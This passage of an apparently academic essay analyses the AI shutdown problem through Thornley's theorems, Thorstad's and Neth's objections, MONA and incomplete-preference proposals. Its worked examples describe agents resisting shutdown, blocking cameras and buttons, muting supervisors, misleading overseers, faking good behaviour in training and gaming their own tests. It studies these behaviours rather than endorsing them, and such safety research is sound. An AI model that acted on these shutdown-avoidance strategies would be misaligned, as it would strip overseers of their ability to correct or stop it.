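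The formula also suggests when an agent would *not* manipulate its button. If the delivery robot thought a press had only a 0.01 probability, it would give up at most 0.8 units to remove the risk. The chance of punishment matters too. Suppose the robot gives up nothing to lock the door, but the supervisor might discover the lock later and scrap the robot, reducing the value of its unpressed lottery from 100 to 20. With the First Theorem's probabilities, the robot would leave the door alone if it thought the chance of this was above 44%.

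### Does patience trade off against shutdownability?

Thornley concludes that there is a worrying trade-off, because more patient agents can be more useful but will also sacrifice more to manipulate their shutdown buttons.

A model with repeated risks of shutdown supports the second half of this claim for one kind of agent. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an agent that gets 1 unit of reward per timestep while it runs. At each timestep, humans shut it down with some fixed probability. The agent can instead spend one timestep taking control, which always works and permanently ends the risk, but reduces its reward by a further one-off amount. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per timestep, the agent takes control if that amount is below 48.75 units. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk,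 the limit is about 3.74 units.

These two cases differ in both patience and risk. With the risk held at 10%, Saklakov's formula gives a limit of about 90 units at a discount factor of 0.99, 3.7 at 0.9 and −0.8 at 0.5. The last limit is negative because taking control means giving up one timestep's reward, and lasting safety from shutdown is worth only about a fifth of that to the agent. At this risk, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.76 would not take control even if it had to give up nothing else.

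A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, also depends on patience. Take a reward function that makes shutting down the best option, and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. If the discount factor is high enough, shutting down is no longer the best option. Patience matters here because the agent may have to get through some bad timesteps first. For example, suppose it would lose 1 unit per timestep for five timesteps and then gain 1 unit per timestep forever, while shutdown gives it nothing. It would choose shutdown if its discount factor were below about 0.87. (Thorstad's objection is to a different assumption, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that performs optimally on the states visited in training.)

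An impatient agent may still prefer not to be shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that holds at any discount rate. In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. For most ways of assigning rewards, shutting down is no more likely to be the best option than entering either room. An impatient agent may therefore give up less to avoid shutdown but still prefer to avoid it. By the First Theorem, such an agent would still manipulate its button when it could do so without giving anything up.

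Patience can also make an agent less likely to manipulate its button, if the benefits come early and the losses come late. Suppose that locking the door gains the robot 10 units at the next timestep but leads to a punishment of 50 units ten timesteps from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain counts as 9 and the punishment as about 17, so the robot doesn't lock the door. With a factor of 0.5, the gain counts as 5 and the punishment as 0.05, so it does. The Third Theorem covers only payments made before the shutdown they influence, so it doesn't rule this out. A designer who relied on later punishment to deter manipulation would want a patient agent.

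Finally, the trade-off depends on Completeness. In an example from Thornley's later paper, an agent can add $1 to a user's bank balance now, or add nothing now and $3 at the next timestep. The probability of being shut down before the $3 arrives is 0.01 either way. If the agent has suitable preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths, it can be patient enough to wait for the $3 without being willing to give up anything to change that probability.

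### Impatient agents

Thornley suggests that we might train impatient agents by giving them higher rewards for achieving their goals sooner. He finds the idea promising but warns that any degree of impatience will leave the agent either less useful or less safe to rely on. The key question for him is whether we can ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

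Impatience makes this easier by limiting what the agent could gain. Suppose the agent gets between 0 and 1 units per timestep while running and nothing after shutdown. With discount factor d, everything from the next timestep onwards is worth at most d / (1 − d) units. This limit is 1 unit when d = 0.5, 9 when d = 0.9 and 99 when d = 0.99. If an agent with d = 0.9 always had to give up more than 9 units to manipulate the button, manipulation would never be worthwhile.

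However, manipulation may require a much smaller sacrifice than that. A robot that can lock the door with one radio command loses at most one timestep's work, worth no more than 1 unit. To guarantee that this loss would deter the robot, designers would need a discount factor below 0.5, and the robot would have to lose the full unit. At that level of impatience, a result ten timesteps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. The limit also disappears if there is no maximum to what the agent can achieve in a timestep, since an unusually good opportunity could then justify any sacrifice.

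Developers may be able to get useful long-term behaviour from an agent that doesn't itself plan for the long term. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, that rewards each action only for its immediate results and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Its actual later results don't affect the reward. This is equivalent to training with a discount factor of 0, except that the overseer's approval supplies the foresight.

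One of their experiments resembles the shutdown problem. An agent in a simple grid world gets 1 unit of reward for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 units per timestep. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one of the two boxes, but it can use one to block the camera's view and then push both in. Blocking the camera takes extra timesteps, so the agent gives up a little reward to avoid being stopped. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to do this. An agent trained to look only one timestep ahead, with good guidance from the overseer, pushed in a single box as intended. With less accurate guidance, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but even when the guidance was very inaccurate, there was a planning horizon that let it perform well without blocking the camera.

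In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, so it could score well with bad code. With MONA, the less patient training method, the model got a lower measured score but was more useful, because it did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

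These results count against the idea that an agent has to be patient to be useful. They don't contradict the Third Theorem, because a MONA-trained agent can violate Pareto Indifference. If we measure utility in deliveries, two trajectories might have the same deliveries and shutdown time, but the overseer might approve of the robot's actions in only one.

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained this way would find it difficult, if not impossible, to discover something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning idea in Go that expert players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who couldn't see why a move was good wouldn't reward it. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting its reward in a single step or trying to mislead the overseer. If the overseer approved a plan without noticing that it would block the shutdown button, training would reward the agent for carrying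 it out.

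## Agents that dislike manipulating the button or respond to shutdown requests

An agent might leave its shutdown button alone because it dislikes manipulating it, even when manipulation would help with its other goals. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley calls this a natural condition to target, but argues that designers couldn't be confident they had trained a reliable aversion. Thorstad thinks agents that care about human wishes would violate the condition anyway once someone asked them to shut down.

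The condition is clearly false of some useful agents, but this doesn't show that designers can in practice rely on its being false whenever it matters.

### Where the proof stops

Suppose the delivery robot maximises expected utility but loses 50 units whenever it tries to manipulate its button, whether or not the attempt works. It then prefers U_Leave to U_Prevent, although they differ only in whether it locked the door. The proof therefore fails at Step 1. It also fails there when locking the door reduces the number of deliveries the robot makes.

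Step 3 therefore fails, because it replaces the lotteries that follow Prevent with those that follow Leave. With the First Theorem's numbers, the robot would value Prevent's low probability of a press at 92 if it could get that probability without locking the door, but no action allows this. Prevent is worth 42, less than Leave's 60.

The table keeps the pressing probabilities at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the pressed lottery at 20, and varies the unpressed lottery:

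| Value of U | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | 20 | −30 | Leave |
| 100 | 42 | 60 | −22 | Leave |
| 1,000 | 852 | 510 | 68 | Prevent |

No agent that satisfies all six conditions prefers Leave to both alternatives, but this robot does in the first two rows. In the first row, where it is indifferent between U and P, even a tiny penalty for manipulation would make it prefer Leave to both. A slight aversion to manipulation could therefore usefully supplement utility indifference, which alone gives an agent no reason to choose Leave when manipulation has no downside.

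Violating the condition does not by itself stop an agent from manipulating the button. A robot that enjoyed locking doors would also violate it, and a robot that disliked only Prevent might still choose Cause.

### An aversion that is too weak

In the second row, preventing the press would gain the robot 0.4 × 80 = 32 units, less than the penalty of 50. In the third row, it would gain 0.4 × 980 = 392 units, so the robot locks the door. This is the same calculation as for the break-even cost, with the penalty in place of lost deliveries.

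At these probabilities, a penalty of 50 is enough as long as U is worth less than 145, and a penalty of 500 would be enough up to 1,270. If U never reached 145 in training, robots with these two penalties would behave identically, so their designers couldn't tell from a robot's behaviour which one they had built.

Thornley worries that an aversion to manipulating the button could keep an agent shutdownable throughout training but fail in deployment, when the agent discovers an opportunity to achieve its goals to an unprecedented extent. He wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to determine how strong their aversions were. The Third Theorem adds to this worry because overcoming an aversion may be one of the sacrifices a patient agent is willing to make.

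### An aversion that is too narrow

Suppose designers train the robot in an environment where it can block its supervisor's way to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. Eventually it stops blocking the way. It may have learned to dislike manipulating the button, or only to dislike standing in the way, since either would produce the same behaviour in training.

A powerful agent would have many other ways to manipulate the button. It could hide behaviour that its supervisor would object to, give misleading arguments against pressing the button, make promises or threats, or get another agent to block the button. Designers could train against each of these methods, but the agent might then learn a separate aversion to each one, which would not stop it from using a method that nobody had thought of.

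For example, suppose the robot has a penalty of 50 for locking the door but none for muting the supervisor's phone, which would prevent a press just as well. Muting the phone is worth 92 and leaving the button alone is worth 60. Even if the robot didn't know of a method like this, it would give up as much as 16 units to search for one if it thought the search had a 0.5 chance of success. A more patient agent would be willing to search longer.

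There also seems to be no simple rule for what counts as manipulation. Thornley (2025) points out that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting it, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. An aversion to anything that changes the probability of a button press would cover every method of manipulation, but it would also discourage the robot from truthfully reporting that its brakes work. The robot needs to be averse to roughly what people would count as manipulation.

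### Four difficulties with training

In the 2025 paper, Thornley calls this approach Reliable Aversion and considers it alongside Full Alignment, which means training agents to always do what we want. Thornley gives four reasons why both might fail.

- Developers might reward the wrong behaviour. If they rewarded the robot whenever its supervisor reported feeling free to press the button, they would also be rewarding it for misleading him.
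- Even with the right rewards, the agent might learn the wrong lesson, as in the example of the blocked path.
- Developers can't check which lesson the agent has learned.
- The agent might start working against its developers partway through training. For example, it might leave its button alone only until they stopped modifying it.

Designers could test for a narrow aversion to manipulating the button by trying more methods of manipulation, and for a weak one by raising the stakes. An agent that behaved well only to get through training would be harder to detect, because it could pass both kinds of test.

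Thornley thinks complexity contributes a lot to all four difficulties, because simpler conditions are easier to train. Reliable Aversion is complex because it depends on what humans prefer. He still considers it a good target and expects it to be our second line of defence, after Full Alignment. He aims to find a third line of defence that would work if both failed.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

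One way to keep the aversion from being too weak is to make it outweigh everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* develops a version of this idea in which a human tells a robot either to shut down or to carry on.

Suppose the robot's preferences about its tasks don't depend on whether it shuts down, and vice versa. The paper proves that the robot can then respect both instructions only if its preference about shutdown depends on which instruction the human gave. This dependence is harder to train than it sounds, because a robot trained on examples that left out the instruction would learn to favour whichever outcome was more common in them. It would then want to stay on, or want to shut down, regardless of what the human said.

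A fixed bonus for obeying the instruction works if it is larger than anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. But gains from several tasks can add up. A bonus of 50 outweighs a gain of 20 on each of two tasks, but not on each of three. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but the robot could not tell good work from bad, since infinity plus 10 is the same as infinity plus 5. The paper's solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers its tasks only to break ties.

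This priority solves the problem of a dislike that is too weak, but not one that is too narrow, because it covers only what the robot classifies as disobedience. The model also assumes that the human's instruction is fixed before the robot acts. A real robot that could talk its supervisor into saying "carry on" would get more done while still obeying perfectly.

We could also try to give strict priority to not influencing the instruction. But strict rules can cause problems. In the paper's example, a robot with an absolute ban on killing might refuse to drive, since every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. According to the paper, shutdown is more tractable because "shut down when told" is relatively clear. That seems right for obeying an instruction, but less so for not influencing one, since almost anything a robot does could affect whether its supervisor wants to switch it off.

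### Thorstad's argument from requests

Thorstad (June 2026) starts with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not. When Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, it does. The dog has an *unconditional* preference for eating the thing but, conditional on being told to drop it, prefers to drop it.

He argues that the First Theorem describes only the unconditional preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. Arguments for existential risk need a claim about an agent that resists shutdown after people have asked it to stop because its actions would lead to catastrophe.

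Thorstad represents this case by adding an earlier state in which a human may request a shutdown. The agent sees whether the human has made a request, updates its beliefs, and then chooses among Prevent, Leave and Cause. A request can affect this choice in two ways.

First, a shutdown request can affect the agent through its beliefs. The request is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results, especially if the human can also express how worried they are. If the agent cares about those results, it may now prefer to shut down. It can still be indifferent to button manipulation as such, in which case the First Theorem still applies but implies that the agent will choose Cause. This violates only the ban on causing a press, which Thorstad drops, and it is hardly alarming if humans have just asked for the shutdown.

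The second is through the agent's trajectories, which now include the request. An agent that respects human wishes might be indifferent to locking the door when nobody has made a request, but it is unlikely to be indifferent to locking it in defiance of one. It would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even if nobody trained it to dislike manipulating buttons.

Thorstad expects defenders of the risk argument to reply that agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, even when people state those preferences emphatically, or that agents will care little about them. He answers that either assumption would need a defence far beyond the theorem. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want. But an agent could fall short of this without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

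On the difficulty of training an aversion, he similarly argues that designers have to train this specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that it is hard to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. This conclusion is compatible with the theorem and with most of what Thornley says about training. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave its button alone in all likely circumstances, most of which involve no catastrophe, while Thorstad wants positive reasons to think that agents would resist shutdown in the catastrophic ones. Doubts about whether an aversion to manipulating the button is reliable mean we lack that assurance, but they don't show that resistance is likely.

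### How much a request tells the agent

Thorstad's first mechanism depends on how the agent interprets a request. Suppose the delivery robot values running safely at 100, shutting down at 20 and causing a disaster at −1,000. It thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on would cause a disaster, so running is worth 89. It also believes that its supervisor would request a shutdown in 90% of the dangerous cases, and in some fraction of the safe ones. By Bayes' theorem:

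| Requests in safe cases | Chance of disaster, given a request | Value of carrying on after a request | Overall value if the robot always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | −424 | 97.4 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 8 | 90.3 |
| 20% | 4.3% | 52 | 82.3 |

In the first two rows, a request makes the robot want to shut down, as Thorstad predicts. In the third, the robot thinks its supervisor requests too many unnecessary shutdowns, so it would rather carry on. It then values always obeying at less than the 89 it would get by blocking requests in advance. So even a robot that shares its supervisor's strong aversion to disasters might disable its button.

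The numbers support Thorstad's suggestion that humans should be able to show how worried they are. If the supervisor used an emphatic request only when he suspected a disaster, the first row would apply, and the robot would stop. If we make the disaster a hundred times worse but also a hundred times less likely, the robot still stops in the first two rows and carries on in the third.

Thorstad describes this mechanism as the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach in which an AI system tries to satisfy human preferences while learning what they are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a simple model of this idea, in which a robot that is uncertain what a somewhat rational human wants has a positive incentive to let the human switch it off.

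Neth, whom Thorstad cites for the opposing view, argues that this incentive can easily disappear. He changes the hotel example so that the robot is more confident. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Proposing the booking and accepting the human's answer is worth 40.5 on average if the answer is always right, but 40.5 − 41e if the answer has a probability e of being misleading. The robot therefore books without asking once e is above about 1.2%.

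The robot in the original example was much less confident, and would keep asking unless more than about 31% of answers were misleading. So robots that are already confident are the most likely to ignore us, and for any non-zero chance of a misleading answer, Neth can construct a robot confident enough not to defer.

A human's answer could mislead the robot because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception. Designers could try to make the robot ignore these possibilities, but it would then have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at many tasks.

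Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. If 2% of answers were misleading, the confident robot would be willing to hear the human's answer but would make the booking whatever she said. An agent that is unsure whether it will update its beliefs correctly might even refuse to listen.

A robot with good reason to distrust a signal arguably should ignore it, and Neth accepts that this looks fine if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the robot was made uncertain so that its designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

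Two further results limit how far designers can rely on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised themselves. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, then learn what the human wants, and then decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human whose choices are imperfectly rational. A perfectly rational human can also appear imperfectly rational if the robot's designers force her to choose between options she can't compare and she answers differently on different days. Developers commonly train language models on such forced choices.

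Neth's argument shows that an agent can care about human preferences and still resist shutdown, but not that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He disputes the claim that uncertainty *guarantees* deference, while allowing that a robot might defer most of the time. His argument therefore supports Thornley's demand for assurance more than it undermines Thorstad's conclusion.

### Acting before anyone asks

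Thorstad's model begins after the human has either requested shutdown or decided not to, but a capable agent could act before then. His own version of the shutdown problem requires agents not to try to prevent shutdown requests when the agents' actions would lead to catastrophe. His two mechanisms have different implications for this requirement.

An agent that learns from shutdown requests has some reason to let them through if unnecessary ones are rare enough. But if an agent merely dislikes defying requests, it has a reason to stop people from making them, and a stronger dislike gives it more to gain by doing so. Suppose the robot loses 500 units if it locks the door after a request, but nothing if it locks the door before one. With the First Theorem's original numbers, locking the door early is worth 92 and leaving the button alone is worth 60, so the robot locks the door early.

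The First Theorem still covers this case. Thorstad accepts that an agent can be indifferent between trajectories that contain no request and differ only in whether it manipulated the button. If such an agent meets the other five conditions, it will reliably act on any preference it has about the button before the request arrives.

Thorstad could reply that an agent that really respects human wishes would also care about requests people would make if they could. That is plausible, and such an agent would leave the door unlocked. But its respect would have to extend to every way of preventing a request, including ways its designers hadn't thought of, so Thornley's question about generality comes up again. Thorstad could still say that ordinary training might produce this broad respect without anyone training for it specifically. Whether it does depends on how AI systems learn, which neither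 the theorem nor the objection settles.

### Following instructions as a goal

A reader of Thornley's online post suggested giving agents the goal of following instructions, so that shutting down on request would be part of the agent's goal instead of an obstacle to it. The reader expected developers to try this first, because it is much easier to work out what one person means by a request than what all of humanity wants for an unlimited future. The agent could also summarise its plan and ask for approval before doing anything with a large impact.

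Thornley agreed that developers would probably train the first highly capable agents to follow instructions, and that success would make those agents shutdownable. But an agent can understand an instruction to shut down and still resist it. Thornley replied that the agent also has to have following instructions as its terminal goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and that this seems to be the hard part.

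The reader accepted this was a hard part, but thought the proposal was still progress because people often worry about specifying the goal correctly in the first place. The reader also thought the proposal would still work if it partly failed, since an operator who noticed a problem in time could tell the agent to shut down.

That last advantage depends on which part fails. If the robot misunderstands delivery instructions but still obeys shutdown instructions, its supervisor can switch it off and fix the problem. If it follows delivery instructions well but has learned to avoid situations in which anyone tells it to stop, the supervisor may not notice a problem until he tries to shut it down.

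## Agents with incomplete preferences

The Second and Third Theorems both assume Completeness, so an agent with the right preferential gaps could avoid their conclusions. Thornley proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. The theorems don't apply to these agents, but the agents ignore how likely an early shutdown is, which makes some of their choices strange.

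### Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories

Thornley calls the pattern he wants **Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories**, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of same-length trajectories.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of different-length trajectories.

Trajectories in which no shutdown signal ever arrives count as having the same length.

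For example, suppose the delivery robot has two short trajectories, with 1 and 2 deliveries, and two long ones, with 5 and 10. It prefers more deliveries to fewer within each length, but has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

These preferences are consistent with Transitivity, which applies only when the agent weakly prefers one trajectory to a second and the second to a third. The robot never weakly prefers a short trajectory to a long one, or the reverse, so all three must have the same length. Within each length, the robot ranks trajectories by deliveries.

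The four missing preferences must be gaps, because if the robot were indifferent between a short trajectory and each of the long ones, Transitivity would make it indifferent between 5 deliveries and 10.

A POST-agent's gaps are much wider than the ice cream customer's, because the agent never prefers one trajectory to another of a different length, no matter how much either improves or worsens. Thornley sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size.

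POST doesn't specify which trajectories of the same length the agent prefers. An agent that cares only about paperclips can satisfy it, so designers don't have to get the agent's goals right first. This is why Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than a reliable aversion to manipulating the button.

### How the three theorems fail to apply

Under the first clause of the Second Theorem, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X, must also prefer Z to Y. The robot is a counterexample. It has no preference between the long trajectory with 5 deliveries and the short one with 2. It prefers the long trajectory with 10 deliveries to the long one with 5, but it still has no preference between the long one with 10 and the short one with 2.

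The fact-finding agent could therefore lack a preference in all 36 of its short-long pairs, whereas Completeness allowed this in at most 6. It could still rank all 15 pairs of short trajectories and all 15 pairs of long ones, the rankings that make it useful.

The Third Theorem fails too. The patient agent that served as its counterexample was a POST-agent, and it would have no preference even between (9, 7,000) and (10, shutdown).

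The First Theorem doesn't assume Completeness, but it applies only if the agent prefers one of the unpressed lottery U and the pressed lottery P to the other. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent shuts down at the next timestep if someone presses the button and later if nobody does, so no trajectory of U has the same length as any trajectory of P. POST covers only preferences between trajectories, so Thornley adds Negative Dominance, a condition on which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. A POST-agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Under Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between U and P, and neither clause of the First Theorem applies.

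Two lotteries can also share only some of their possible trajectory lengths, for example if one action might lead to a short or a long trajectory and another can lead only to a short one. Thornley argues that the agent should lack a preference here too. He constructs six lotteries, each better than the next in two of three equally likely cases and incomparable with it in the third. The sixth is better than the first in the same way, so an agent that based its preferences on these advantages would have cyclical preferences. This leaves the agent with preferences only between *same-length lotteries*, which give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

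### The desired behaviour already implies gaps

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth reaches incomplete preferences from the opposite direction, by starting with the behaviour we want and asking what preferences it reveals. An agent reveals a preference when it spends resources to get one outcome instead of another.

Suppose the button stays unpressed in outcomes A1 and A2, someone presses it in outcome B, and A2 is better for the task than A1. A useful agent will spend resources to get A2 instead of A1. An agent that leaves its button alone won't spend resources to move between A1 and B, or between A2 and B, in either direction. If an agent is useful and leaves its button alone, it can't be indifferent in both cases, because by Transitivity it would then be indifferent between A1 and A2. So its revealed preferences have at least one gap.

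This is close to the Second Theorem in reverse, and Thornley agreed with it in the comments. It means that if an agent obeys Transitivity and never sacrifices anything to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, it must have incomplete preferences over outcomes.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a formal treatment from December 2025, attributes incomplete preferences to the human rather than the robot. Its solution to the shutdown problem is instead the strict priority for obedience described in the previous section.

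### Neutrality+

An agent with no preference about its button might still choose Prevent at random. Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent won't give up anything to shift probability between lotteries it has no preference between. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Together with POST, this condition implies that the agent won't give up anything to change when it shuts down.

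Some choices remain open, because one action may be better for the agent at one length and worse at another. A stronger condition settles these:

**Neutrality+.** Let X and Y be same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. The agent deterministically chooses X over Y if

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

Here X₁ is the lottery that X gives if the trajectory has length 1, and u₁ measures the expected utility of lotteries of that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula.

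We can apply this to the paperclip example from the section on the Third Theorem, in which resisting shutdown gave up 1 paperclip and lowered the probability of an early shutdown from 0.9 to 0.1:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Neutrality+ sum | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown. The neutral agent allows it because, whenever shutdown comes, the agent will have one more paperclip if it hasn't resisted. If Thornley is right that resisting nearly always uses up resources, almost all cases of resistance are like this one.

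The agent can have accurate beliefs about all of this, including that resisting would work, but it behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Such a person would still save for retirement. Similarly, an agent choosing between $1 now and $3 at the next timestep would wait, because taking the money now gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting gives 0 + 3 = 3.

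These sums give every trajectory length equal weight. If waiting paid only $1.50, the agent would therefore take the $1, even if the chance of a shutdown before the larger payment were only 1%. Designers can correct this by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries, so that a dollar counts for more at some lengths than at others. If a dollar counted 99 times as much in the longer trajectory, the agent would wait for the $1.50.

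But the weights are part of the agent's preferences, so they don't change when its beliefs do. If the agent learned that the chance of an early shutdown had risen to 90%, it would still wait. Thornley criticises Armstrong's indifferent agents for making long-term investments that they probably won't survive to collect, and a neutral agent with fixed weights can make the same mistake.

### Complete preferences in deployment

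Thornley says that agents satisfying Neutrality+ will have complete preferences over all the options they face in deployment. He argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no observation could then change its mind, and it might bet everything it had against that length for no gain. Every choice in deployment will therefore be between same-length lotteries, and Neutrality+ ranks all of these by a single number. The agent's preferences have gaps only in training, where designers offer it choices between different lengths.

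This is consistent with Wentworth's argument. He infers an agent's preferences between *outcomes* from what it would pay to shift probability between them, but the neutral agent ranks whole lotteries, and no single ranking of outcomes explains why it pays for some shifts and never for others.

It also means that incompleteness can't fully explain how the agent avoids the theorems. In deployment its preferences are complete and transitive, so it satisfies the Second Theorem among the lotteries it can choose. If two of these lotteries are tied and we improve what one gives at some length, the agent prefers that one. But changing the probability of a press doesn't change what the agent gets at any length, so it never breaks a tie.

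### Neutrality+ violates Better Chances

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate Independence. The First Theorem doesn't assume Independence, but it does assume Better Chances. We can test that condition with two lotteries and an even mixture of them:

| Lottery | Chance of short | Utility if short | Chance of long | Utility if long | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
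| Y | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half X, half Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 |

The agent prefers X to Y, so Better Chances requires it to prefer a 0.5 chance of X (and otherwise Y) to Y for certain. Instead, it ranks this mixture far below both X and Y. The long trajectory is worth 10 under X, but most long trajectories in the mixture come from Y, where they are worth nothing. If the agent had Y, it would therefore refuse a coin flip that would either give it X or leave it with Y.

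So Neutrality+ violates Better Chances, and with it betweenness, which is in tension with Thornley's 2024 defence of Better Chances. The First Theorem still doesn't apply, because the agent has no preference between U and P and also violates one of the six conditions. In a shutdown-influencing state, the lack of preference is enough. Prevent, Leave and Cause give the same utility at each length, so their sums are equal.

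A similar problem affects one of the premises from which Thornley derives Neutrality+, a revised version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. Suppose each trajectory length is as likely under lottery X as under lottery Y, and the agent is indifferent between X and Y. The premise requires the agent to remain indifferent if we mix each with any third lottery Z. Let X be an even chance of a short trajectory worth 10 or a long one worth 0, and let Y be an even chance of a short one worth 0 or a long one worth 10. Both sums are 10. If we mix each half and half with a short trajectory worth 0, the sum for X falls to 3.3, because its short trajectories now include some worth 0, but the sum for Y stays at 10.

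Taken literally, the premise therefore contradicts Neutrality+. Thornley's proofs use the premise only where Z shares no lengths with X and Y or gives each length the same probability as they do. Restricting it to those cases removes the contradiction, and the proofs still work.

### When a neutral agent would resist

Ignoring the probability of each length has a side effect that Soares and colleagues also found in utility indifference: an incentive to manage the news. In Thornley's example, an agent has made $2 and is waiting for a coin to land. If the coin lands one way, the agent will keep running but make nothing more. If it lands the other way, the agent could make another $3, but someone will probably shut it down first. The agent could build a robot in advance that would resist shutdown only in the second case:

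| Outcome | Don't build | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on, total $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early shutdown, total $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Runs on, total $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average if it runs on | $2.50 | $3.33 |

A neutral agent has $2 after an early shutdown whether or not it builds the robot, so building the robot looks better to it, even though the robot's purpose is to resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent has to bind itself in advance, because it won't pay anything to resist once the coin has landed. Building the robot also uses up resources. If it costs $1, the sums are 4.5 without the robot and 3.33 with it, so the agent doesn't build it. With equal weights, the break-even cost is about 42 cents. Designers would therefore have to keep such commitments expensive, as they would manipulation for an impatient agent. Thornley adds that a neutral agent would use the cheapest method, which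 humans would probably notice easily.

A neutral agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and is still running later. Resisting then has a sum of 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown has a sum of 4. But the agent would take surviving after a feeble attempt as even stronger evidence of power. In Thornley's example, a feeble attempt has a sum of 11 and raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001, so the agent resists in a way that almost certainly fails.

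The agent could also block the button by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

### Money pumps and sticking to a plan

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that they make an agent exploitable. Suppose the delivery robot has a long trajectory with 10 deliveries. Someone offers to swap it for a short trajectory with 2 deliveries, and the robot accepts because it has no preference between them. The person then offers to swap the short trajectory for a long one with 9 deliveries, and the robot accepts again. It now has 9 deliveries when it could have kept 10. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An agent that noticed the danger might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself.

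Thornley replies that the robot can make a plan and stick to it. If it plans never to end up with 9 deliveries when it could have had 10, it will refuse the second swap. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way. Thornley says their objection doesn't matter for engineering, as long as we can train agents to choose this way.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for such choices. The agent starts with the plans it now finds acceptable, rules out any that were previously strictly worse than another of these plans, and picks any that remain. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Avoiding money pumps therefore doesn't require complete preferences.

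### Do the gaps fill in?

Wentworth's second worry is that a capable agent may act as if the gaps in its preferences had been filled in, a process that he and Petersen call *trammelling*. Suppose the robot expects a press with probability 0.5, one delivery without a press with probability 0.4, and two deliveries without a press with probability 0.1. It could commit to causing a press in some cases where it would have made one delivery, and to preventing a press in equally probable cases where it could then make two deliveries. If each set of cases has probability 0.2, the chance of a press is still 0.5, but the average number of deliveries when there is no press rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

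A reader of Wentworth's post asked why this would be bad if the button was pressed just as often. Someone replied that humans want to choose *when* to press it. The robot would cause presses they didn't want and prevent ones they did.

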